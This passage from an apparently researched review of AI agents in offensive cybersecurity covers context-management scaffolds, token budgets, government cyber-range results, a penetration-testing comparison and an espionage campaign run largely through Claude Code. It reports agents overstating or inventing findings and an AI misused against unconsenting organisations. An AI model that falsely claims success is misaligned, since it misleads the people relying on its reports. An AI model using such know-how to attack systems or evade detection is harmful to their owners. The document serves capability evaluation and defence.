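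In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) describe a scaffold that decides what to delete without having a model summarise the history. They object to ordinary compaction because it loses information unpredictably, obscures which finding led to which decision, may introduce invented facts, and delays the agent. In tests by Chen, Pan and colleagues, compaction took 26% to 44% of the total running time.

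In Semenov and Dorofeev's scaffold, the agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When it finishes exploring, it writes a short description of what it learned. When it starts an action, it names the explorations that the action depends on. If the context grows too long, the scaffold first removes old actions, since their effects are still visible in the files. It removes the details of an exploration only after it has removed every action that relied on them. It never removes the user's instructions.

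In one reported run, an agent completed 89 tasks in a row, using 80 million tokens in total with a context limit of 80,000, and did about as well as agents that started each task afresh. This is good evidence that an agent can keep working for a very long time without deteriorating. It is weaker evidence about memory, because agents that remembered nothing from earlier tasks did about as well, which suggests that the tasks did not depend on one another. A penetration test does depend on earlier findings. The scaffold's deletion rule might also cause trouble there. If the agent labelled a failed attack as an action, the scaffold would delete it early, and since a failed attack usually leaves nothing behind on the target, this would often delete the only record of the failure.

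A scaffold can also keep the main context short by handing work to subagents that return only a brief result. Semenov and Dorofeev describe one such system, Context-Folding, whose main history stayed near 8,000 tokens while the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. Its developers had to train the model to divide the work well.

Subagents are useful when a subtask produces a lot of text but only a short answer, such as searching a long scan for one service. But the main agent must tell the subagent everything it needs, and the subagent must report everything that might matter later. In the 2023 phishing experiment, the agent asked for research on a student without mentioning the university. A subagent's report is also a summary, so it can omit or distort information like other summaries.

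### Structured records in a penetration test

A structured record is meant to prevent such losses by specifying what the agent must write down. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct test of this idea for hacking. Its agent, Intentest, stores its progress in a database as a network of facts and intents. A fact is something the agent has verified about the target, and an intent is a proposed next move that depends on one or more facts. For example, the fact that the agent has a working password could lead to the intent to log in to a particular service, and a successful login would become a new fact.

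Facts and intents alternate along every path, and no path leads back to its starting point. The agent cannot change a fact once it has recorded it, and the scaffold rejects any intent that is not based on a recorded fact. The agent therefore can't base further steps on an invented password unless the password has passed verification. Several copies of the model can work on different intents at once, and they communicate only through the shared record.

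The scaffold also tries to save the results of unfinished work. It normally gives a copy of the model 180 seconds to pursue an intent. When the time runs out, it tells the copy to stop attacking and gives it another 90 seconds to record any partial findings. The intent then returns to the queue, where another copy can take it up. The design has no separate status for a failed approach, so whether the next copy avoids the same mistake depends on what the previous one recorded.

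Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared Intentest with five other agents on web security tasks from real capture-the-flag competitions. All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had at most 40 rounds per task. The table gives the number of tasks each agent solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Easy (11) | Medium (11) | Hard (12) | All (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
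| Intentest | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 (88.2%) |
| VulnBot | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 (44.1%) |
| Claude Code | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 (41.2%) |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 (35.3%) |
| PentestGPT | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 (29.4%) |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (8.8%) |

VulnBot's components also share a memory, but in plain text. Its failed runs contained errors that a better record might prevent. It confused its own machine with the target and searched for the flag in the wrong place. It once missed a flag in the middle of a long output because the model left the flag out of its summary. It repeated stages it had already completed and began treating flags it had already found as doubtful. In other cases it declared success after working out how an attack might succeed, without obtaining the flag.

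Intentest's four remaining failures were mostly what Deng and colleagues call capability gaps, which a better record of the run would probably not close. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the hard tasks it failed as expert-level problems that require combining several weaknesses and knowing in detail how the underlying software works. On the one medium task it failed, Intentest found the file containing the flag but could not gain the privileges to read it.

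The comparison can't establish that the structured record accounts for the whole difference, because Intentest and VulnBot also differ in their tools and in how they divide the work, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They could not remove the record from Intentest to measure its effect, because the rest of the system depends on it. They did remove a component that suggests next moves based on earlier published attacks. Without it, Intentest solved the same tasks but needed an average of 11 rounds per success instead of seven. The suggestions therefore reduced the number of rounds, while the ability to solve the tasks came from some combination of the record, the scheduling and the model.

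Claude Code's score of zero on the hard tasks is also difficult to attribute to forgetting. Its instructions allowed it to give up on a task that seemed unsolvable, and it stopped after an average of 20.5 rounds on these tasks, about half the limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues wrote the instructions and note that the wording may have influenced the results.

The other agents probably didn't fail because the model's window was too small, either. DeepSeek presents V4 as a model for million-token contexts, and 40 rounds would have to average 25,000 tokens each to fill a window of that size. If the agents lost information, it was probably because their scaffolds shortened the results or failed to pass them on, or because the model overlooked text that was still in its prompt. A structured record can help with both problems, since it gives the model a few verified facts instead of a long history.

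PentestGPT v2 provides a smaller but better controlled estimate. Adding an external memory to an agent that already had good tools and planning raised its success rate on web challenges from 77% to 85%. Intentest's much larger lead probably comes from planning and scheduling as well as memory. Intentest was tested only on web applications, so its results don't show whether the record would still be useful in a company network with hundreds of machines, where the agent would have far more facts to choose from.

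## Token budgets, newer models and results in simulated networks

An agent that carries its findings through compaction can keep working long after its context window first fills up. Its token budget then limits how far it gets. Most of the tests described so far set tight limits, such as 15 steps per task in Cybench or 40 rounds for Intentest. AISI has since given agents up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and in 2026 some of them completed attacks on entire simulated networks.

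### Why a run uses more tokens than its window holds

Unlike a context window, a token budget counts the history again at every step, because the model rereads it. In the formal model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the agent reads the task statement and all its earlier output at each step, then adds a fixed number of new tokens.

Leave out the task statement and let each step add s tokens. The first step processes s tokens, the second 2s and the nth ns, so n steps process

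s + 2s + … + ns = s·n(n + 1)/2

A run of 540 steps with 500 tokens each leaves a history of 270,000 tokens. Because the model processes the whole history so far at each step, it processes 500 × 540 × 541/2 tokens in total, or about 73 million. Doubling the number of steps would double the history but roughly quadruple the total, to 292 million.

Compaction slows this growth. The AISI scaffold compacts the context once it exceeds 130,000 tokens, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). If each summary takes 10,000 tokens, the context grows from 10,000 to 130,000 tokens between compactions, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The table shows how many steps some of AISI's budgets would allow at 500 tokens per step (the step and summary sizes are only illustrative).

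| Token budget | Steps | New text in the whole run (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 100 | 50,000 |
| 10 million | 200 | 100,000 |
| 50 million | 735 | 368,000 |
| 100 million | 1,450 | 725,000 |

This agent would use up a budget of 2.5 million tokens before it had filled half of a 128,000-token context window.

Budgets from different studies are hard to compare because evaluators count different things. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning, but leave out the tokens of any other model that judges its answers. Other evaluators limit output tokens, turns or running time. For one software benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that a limit of 250 turns corresponds to as many as 16 million tokens, or up to 64,000 per turn, most of which must be history the model had already read. Their paper also gives the usual limit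 for a set of exam questions as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another.

Rereading also accounts for much of the cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models did in multi-round coding conversations. Input tokens drove the cost, even with the provider's discount for text it had already processed.

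### What agents did with larger budgets

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for long runs, because a larger token budget mostly made failed runs more expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that many earlier models soon stopped improving because they struggled to keep track of their situation, recover from failures and plan far ahead.

AISI and Irregular tested how larger budgets affected models released before and during November 2025, each using a subset of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of context compaction. All the models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose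 from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The newer and older models had the same type of scaffold, so better memory aids can't explain why the newer ones gained more from the extra steps. An older model with compaction also had a record of its work but gained less. AISI could not say precisely how much the scaffold and the model each contributed, and it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates exactly.

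In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that would require 200 million.

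Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues trace this regular pattern to the individual tasks in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. A model tends to need a similar number of tokens each time it solves a particular task, so its chance of success on that task rises over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The range differs between tasks, and if the ranges are spread out evenly enough, the average success rate rises smoothly as the budget grows.

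Several short attempts are therefore a poor substitute for one long one. If a model usually needs about 20 million tokens to solve a task, ten attempts with 2 million each will probably all fail. A single 20-million-token attempt can succeed, but only if the agent can still use what it learned in the first few million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among several attempts helped least when the agent worked in an environment that keeps its state, such as a computer it can change.

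*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* finds that higher token use did not bring higher success rates. This is compatible with the results on larger budgets, because the paper compares the amounts that agents actually used, while AISI varied the amount they were allowed to use. Stuck agents use a lot of tokens, so the longest runs include many failures. Raising the limit gives an unfinished run more time and cannot undo a success that came earlier in the run.

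More time is most useful when an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, where answers are hard to check, McFadyen and colleagues found that no model gained much beyond 16,000 tokens. On difficult exam questions, letting models submit repeatedly raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. Hacking provides some of this feedback, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. In AISI's hacking tests, the scaffold also gave agents feedback on whether they had completed the task, but not on partial progress.

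McFadyen and colleagues ran ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens. The success rates of all ten were still rising at the limit, so it was too low to show everything the models could do. The newer models solved more tasks, solved them more consistently and tended to need fewer output tokens. The improvements in success rate and consistency were largest on the hardest tasks.

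Long runs were also affordable. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60, while runs on Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 each. Irregular recommends measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the token budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

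### Token needs and human working time

Longer tasks need larger budgets, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates how much larger. For 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the researchers took the cheapest successful run by any model and compared its token use with the time a skilled person would need. The results follow a power law,

T = c·hᵃ

where T is the number of tokens, h is the human time, c is a constant, and the exponent a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of the task thus multiplies the tokens required by between 1.6 and 2.

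This growth is slower than the rereading formula suggests. If an agent took twice as many steps on a task that was twice as long, and reread everything, it would need four times the tokens. The exponent could be 1 or less because compaction limits the history, or because agents need proportionally fewer steps on tasks that take people longer.

AISI says, in summary, that an agent uses thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The jump from millions to billions is hard to reconcile with the fitted exponent. A working week is 40 times as long as an hour, so it should need at most 40 times as many tokens, which would usually mean tens or hundreds of millions.

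A person's working time also gives only a rough idea of how many tokens an agent will need. No model completed the 20-hour range The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. At that rate, an eight-hour task would require 12 million. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a limit of 2.5 million, solved five of AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Even so, a test with a small fixed budget will tend to cut off the longest tasks first, and an agent that fails such a task may have run out of tokens.

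### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither range has defenders, and agents face no penalty for triggering alerts.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 stages of The Last Ones, while the newest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the person running the agent needed no special skill to get them.

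Changing the model made much more difference than changing the token budget. Opus 4.6 got almost six times as far as GPT-4o with the same number of tokens, while giving a model ten times as many tokens got it at most about 1.6 times as far.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 stages (69%), but the researchers estimated that those stages would take an expert only about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). The later stages take longer, so counting stages makes a partial attack look closer to success than it was. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole range from 14 hours to 20, which shows how uncertain such figures are. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 stages, and none got past the third.

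AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* in April 2026. Anthropic's new model was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 stages, as many as the best run in the earlier study, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the parts that resemble an ordinary office network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

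GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in two of ten attempts and failed to complete Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new results for both models:

| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
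| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | Not given |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that perform similarly. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as three successes versus six would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is a clearer advance, because no model had done it before.

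Some of the successful attacks probably continued after the scaffold had replaced much of the original history with a summary. In those runs, Mythos Preview either kept the credentials it needed or found them again. McFadyen and colleagues describe the protocol for these ranges as nearly identical to that of their main experiment, which compacted the history at 130,000 tokens. If each summary were 10,000 tokens long, a run of 30 million tokens would go through one compaction with steps of 500 tokens and 17 with steps of 5,000.

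Weaker models still stall partway, and it is hard to tell why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until stage 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. AISI notes that this result doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next stage or couldn't sustain a long plan. Testers could find out by restarting the agent where it stalled, with everything it had found.

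Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to such a run. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two models.

In June 2026, the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab published *AgentCyberRange*, a set of ranges on which performance was less consistent. Leading systems could exploit real web vulnerabilities and move through company-like networks, but they overlooked possible ways in, struggled with long chains of actions after gaining access, and produced very different results from one run to the next. The 2026 results on The Last Ones also varied. Even the newer version of Mythos Preview failed in four of ten attempts.

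### Cyber time horizons and their doubling times

AISI had only two ranges, too few to measure a trend, so it calculated 80% time horizons from its narrower hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

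The doubling time also depends on the token budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the corresponding doubling times in days. The last column of the table shows how much growth each would produce if it continued for a year.

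| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Models of the past year, 2.5 million tokens | 67–91 days | 16–44 times |
| Models of the past year, 50 million tokens | 40–50 days | 160–560 times |

The estimates differ greatly, and the fastest are also the least certain, because they cover only about a year of releases and the tasks were nearly too easy for that year's strongest models. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI wrote at the time that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. It later put the horizon of the leading models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure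 is longer than any task in the May suite, so it depends heavily on the fitted curve.

The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. The February trend doesn't depend on any one model, though, since leaving out a single model moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The February doubling time is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data on software tasks.

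### Zero Energy

Once models could complete both ranges, AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

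The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, its network has three separately managed Windows environments, for general business, administration and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for attacks. The agent started without login details on a machine that could reach the network. It had to gain administrative control of the research environment and prove this by recovering the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password.

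AISI gave the agents this objective without hints or internet access, and had not deliberately created a way to achieve it. The results for the three OpenAI models were as follows.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

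Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These results are much more consistent than Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on the easier range. A model with a success rate below 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time, though such a streak does not prove that a model always succeeds. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the corresponding threshold is 76%. Both thresholds apply only to repeated attacks on this one network.

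The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. If this total counts tokens each time the model rereads them, as in AISI's earlier tests, it would cover about 540 steps of 500 tokens each with the full history in the prompt, or one step every 103 seconds. With compaction at 130,000 tokens, it would cover about 1,110 steps. The agent would have produced only about 270,000 tokens of new text in the first case and 555,000 in the second.

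According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is nearly the opposite of what testers saw in 2023, when agents repeated failed commands and misdiagnosed their errors. To work this way, the models needed to keep the results of their experiments available, though they may have saved them in files rather than in their context.

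GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. It probably did not lack the basic skills, since Irregular found that it succeeded at 94% of separate network-attack tasks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. It may have missed the less obvious ideas that an unplanned route required. It may have made slightly more errors and left them uncorrected, which would matter more in a long attack. Or it may have lost track of its findings. A score of zero is compatible with all three explanations, so it isn't evidence that memory is still the main limit.

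CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"* relays AISI's view that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts, even though it kept raising them during the year. But the institute also listed many ways in which the range was easier than a real target:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions available to the public.
- The protective software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion.
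- One group of Windows protections, including a feature that guards stored credentials, was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines had software updates only from before September 2026.
- The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises. It had no real users, no cloud identity services and none of the old systems that accumulate in most organisations.
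- The goal was narrow, since the agent had to recover one credential and did not have to steal data or keep its access.

Some of these differences may have made Zero Energy harder than many real networks. For example, it lacked the old, forgotten systems that often give an attacker an easier way in. AISI also noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

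The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but they began in roughly the position of an attacker who has already got past the outer defences. The success rates therefore apply to an attack from inside the network and do not show whether either model could have got that far from outside. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the isolation between parts of the network in the next version and test agents from both starting positions.

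## What carries over to real and defended systems

Zero Energy had no planted route to success, but nobody depended on the network or guarded it. An attack on a working organisation differs in ways that affect how much an agent gains from persistence.

### What a live target adds

A capture-the-flag task always has a solution, but a real network may have no weakness the agent can exploit. An agent that has failed ten times therefore has to decide whether to keep looking without knowing whether another path will work. It also has far more to read, because a large network can contain thousands of machines. Most of them are irrelevant to the attack, and some of their responses are misleading.

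Failure costs more as well. A failed attempt on AISI's early, undefended ranges used up tokens and little else. On a live target, the same failure might lead a defender to cut off the agent's access. Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of ending the whole attack. Even with unlimited retries, the agent completes the stage with probability

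p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability p = 0.9 and failure carries no risk, the agent always completes a 32-stage attack eventually. If one failure in ten ends the attack, the agent completes it 70% of the time, and if half of failures end it, the agent completes it 18% of the time. An agent that forgets a failure and repeats it therefore wastes tokens and risks discovery again for no benefit.

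Successful actions can also give an agent away. If each action had a 1% chance of exposing it, an agent that took 540 actions would have only a 0.4% chance of going unnoticed. But a defender who receives an alert still has to read it, understand it and respond before the agent reaches its goal. AISI made this point about Zero Energy in a passage that Mathur quotes, which says that a real attacker would first have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace whoever was watching it.

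### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a live network with real users. The network, in a large research university's computer science department, had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Every participant received an account with a student's permissions, so nobody had to break in entirely from outside.

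The researchers paid ten professional testers $2,000 each for up to ten hours of work. They also ran two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, and six combinations of existing agents and models. ARTEMIS has a supervising model that hands tasks to subagents, and a separate component that checks findings before the agent submits them. It was built for long runs, so it keeps a task list and notes, and periodically summarises its progress, clears its context and resumes. Each version ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

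Participants earned points for each vulnerability based on how hard it was to find and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. If they confirmed a vulnerability without exploiting it, they lost a few points instead of earning the points for exploitation. The table shows every agent that found a vulnerability, along with the highest- and lowest-scoring professionals.

| Rank of 15 | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
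|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The researchers designed the scoring system themselves, but the result doesn't depend much on how they combined the points. The agent would still have come second on severity alone and third on technical complexity alone.

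ARTEMIS was less accurate than the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports, and 69 of the group's 71 findings were correct. The two versions of ARTEMIS got 15 of 22 right, even though the agent checked its findings before submitting them. In one case it reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the logins had failed. The server had returned a code that normally indicates success, but had only sent the agent back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once. The scoring formula does not deduct points for false reports, but during a real attack such a mistake could lead the agent to pursue a route that does not exist.

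Most of the other agents gave up early. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time. Two agents refused the task, and a third, Incalmo, stalled during early reconnaissance. Lin and colleagues observed that the agents that got further mostly submitted what a scanner would find, then lost track of the larger goal.

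The scaffold made much more difference on the university network than in short exercises. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the Cybench capture-the-flag tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent when both used the same model. This would make sense if planning and record-keeping matter mainly on large targets. But the two agents also differed in their use of subagents and in how long they kept working, and each configuration ran only once.

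To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some vulnerabilities, the researchers had the GPT-5 version look again for four of them, with hints of varying detail. It found each one at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent could carry out these attacks and had trouble mainly with recognising where to try them. It also tended to report a finding and move on, when the best professionals would have used it to get further. On one machine, it reported two minor misconfigurations but missed a flaw that 80% of the professionals found and that would have given it control. The flaw required working through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly.

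One professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS would have started a subagent on it immediately. All the professionals missed a weakness in an old server because their browsers would not load its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line, found the weakness.

The study provides little evidence about how agents would fare against active defence, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher also watched each agent and could stop it. The results therefore show how well agents of 2025 could find weaknesses in a real, cluttered network whose staff had agreed not to interfere.

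### An espionage campaign run largely by a model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attacks on about 30 organisations that had not consented to them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

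Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, looked for vulnerabilities, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it extracted. Human operators chose the targets and had to give approval before the model moved from reconnaissance to exploitation, used stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, or took data out. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's short involvement still mattered, because it covered the decisions where a mistake was most likely to waste or expose the operation.

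Forgetting does not seem to have hindered the campaign much. A program around the model kept track of each attack, and the model recorded services, credentials and progress in files, so it could resume work over several days without the operators having to piece together what had happened. Attackers were already using external memory against live targets in 2025, with a model much weaker than those of late 2026.

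False claims of success were a bigger problem. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. ARTEMIS had the same weakness on the university network, though it used different models for a different purpose, so the weakness was probably common among agents of that period.

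Anthropic, whose model the attackers used, wrote the account and didn't report how often the model's claims were false. The handful of intrusions out of 30 isn't a success rate for the model, because people made some of the key decisions and Anthropic banned the accounts over the ten days after it discovered the campaign.

### From single challenges to hardened targets

Irregular cited this campaign as evidence that current models are both useful and unreliable. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which covers results up to late 2025, describes a gap between how models performed on single tasks and on whole attacks, though the newest models were beginning to narrow it. The best models scored near zero on the company's hardest private challenges until mid-2025, and about 60% a few months later. But in large or noisy environments, they still needed people to set goals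 and correct errors.

Irregular found that these models usually wrote correct commands and proposed sensible next checks on a particular service. But they could not reliably keep a strategy going over thousands of interactions, remember the layout of a network as the context window filled, or abandon a plan that had failed. Irregular was wary of relying on these weaknesses for security, because it did not know how long they would last.

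By September 2026 they had become less pronounced. The table compares two OpenAI models' average success rates in Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single challenges: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single challenges: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
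| Real software and hardware: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real software and hardware: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real software and hardware: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real software and hardware: Elite | 0% | 0% |

The multi-stage attacks require an agent to plan, adapt and recover from failures, the skills Irregular had found weakest in 2025 models. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's success rate and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. But its success rate averaged 59%, so it still failed many attempts, and an attacker who raises an alarm may not get another attempt.

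Evasion, or avoiding detection, hardly improved. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 single challenges at least once. Since it never failed in the other two groups, the two it did not solve must have been evasion challenges. There are few evasion challenges, so the score is imprecise, but the comparison suggests that a model can become much better at breaking into systems without becoming any better at going unnoticed.

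Irregular labelled its challenges on real software and hardware from Easy to Elite, according to how difficult it expected each one to be. The labels are only a rough guide, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

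OpenAI's own assessment appears to contradict this. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out how capable a model must be before OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches its highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, if it can do either of the following:

- without human intervention, find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them;
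- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one level below Critical. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first model to do so.

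The main evidence came from expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control.

Irregular's browser test was easier in this respect, because the testers had switched off the sandbox. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited a vulnerability in a common browser, but it would have needed a further vulnerability to attack an ordinary installation. The two assessments can still both be right, because they are based on different tests and Irregular does not define "fully hardened" or identify the targets that withstood the model. Experts led OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI does not explain how much they contributed.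 It also describes only two hardened products, which makes it hard to judge whether the model can attack "many".

AISI uses "hardened" differently again, in Zero Energy, to describe how the network was configured and protected. This is separate from how secure the software is, since a well-configured network may contain vulnerable software and a hardened browser can run on a badly configured network. OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. AISI's later result is closer to the other condition for the Critical level, which is carrying out an attack from start to finish when given only a general goal, but the network was simulated and no one was defending it.

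### Tests with active defenders

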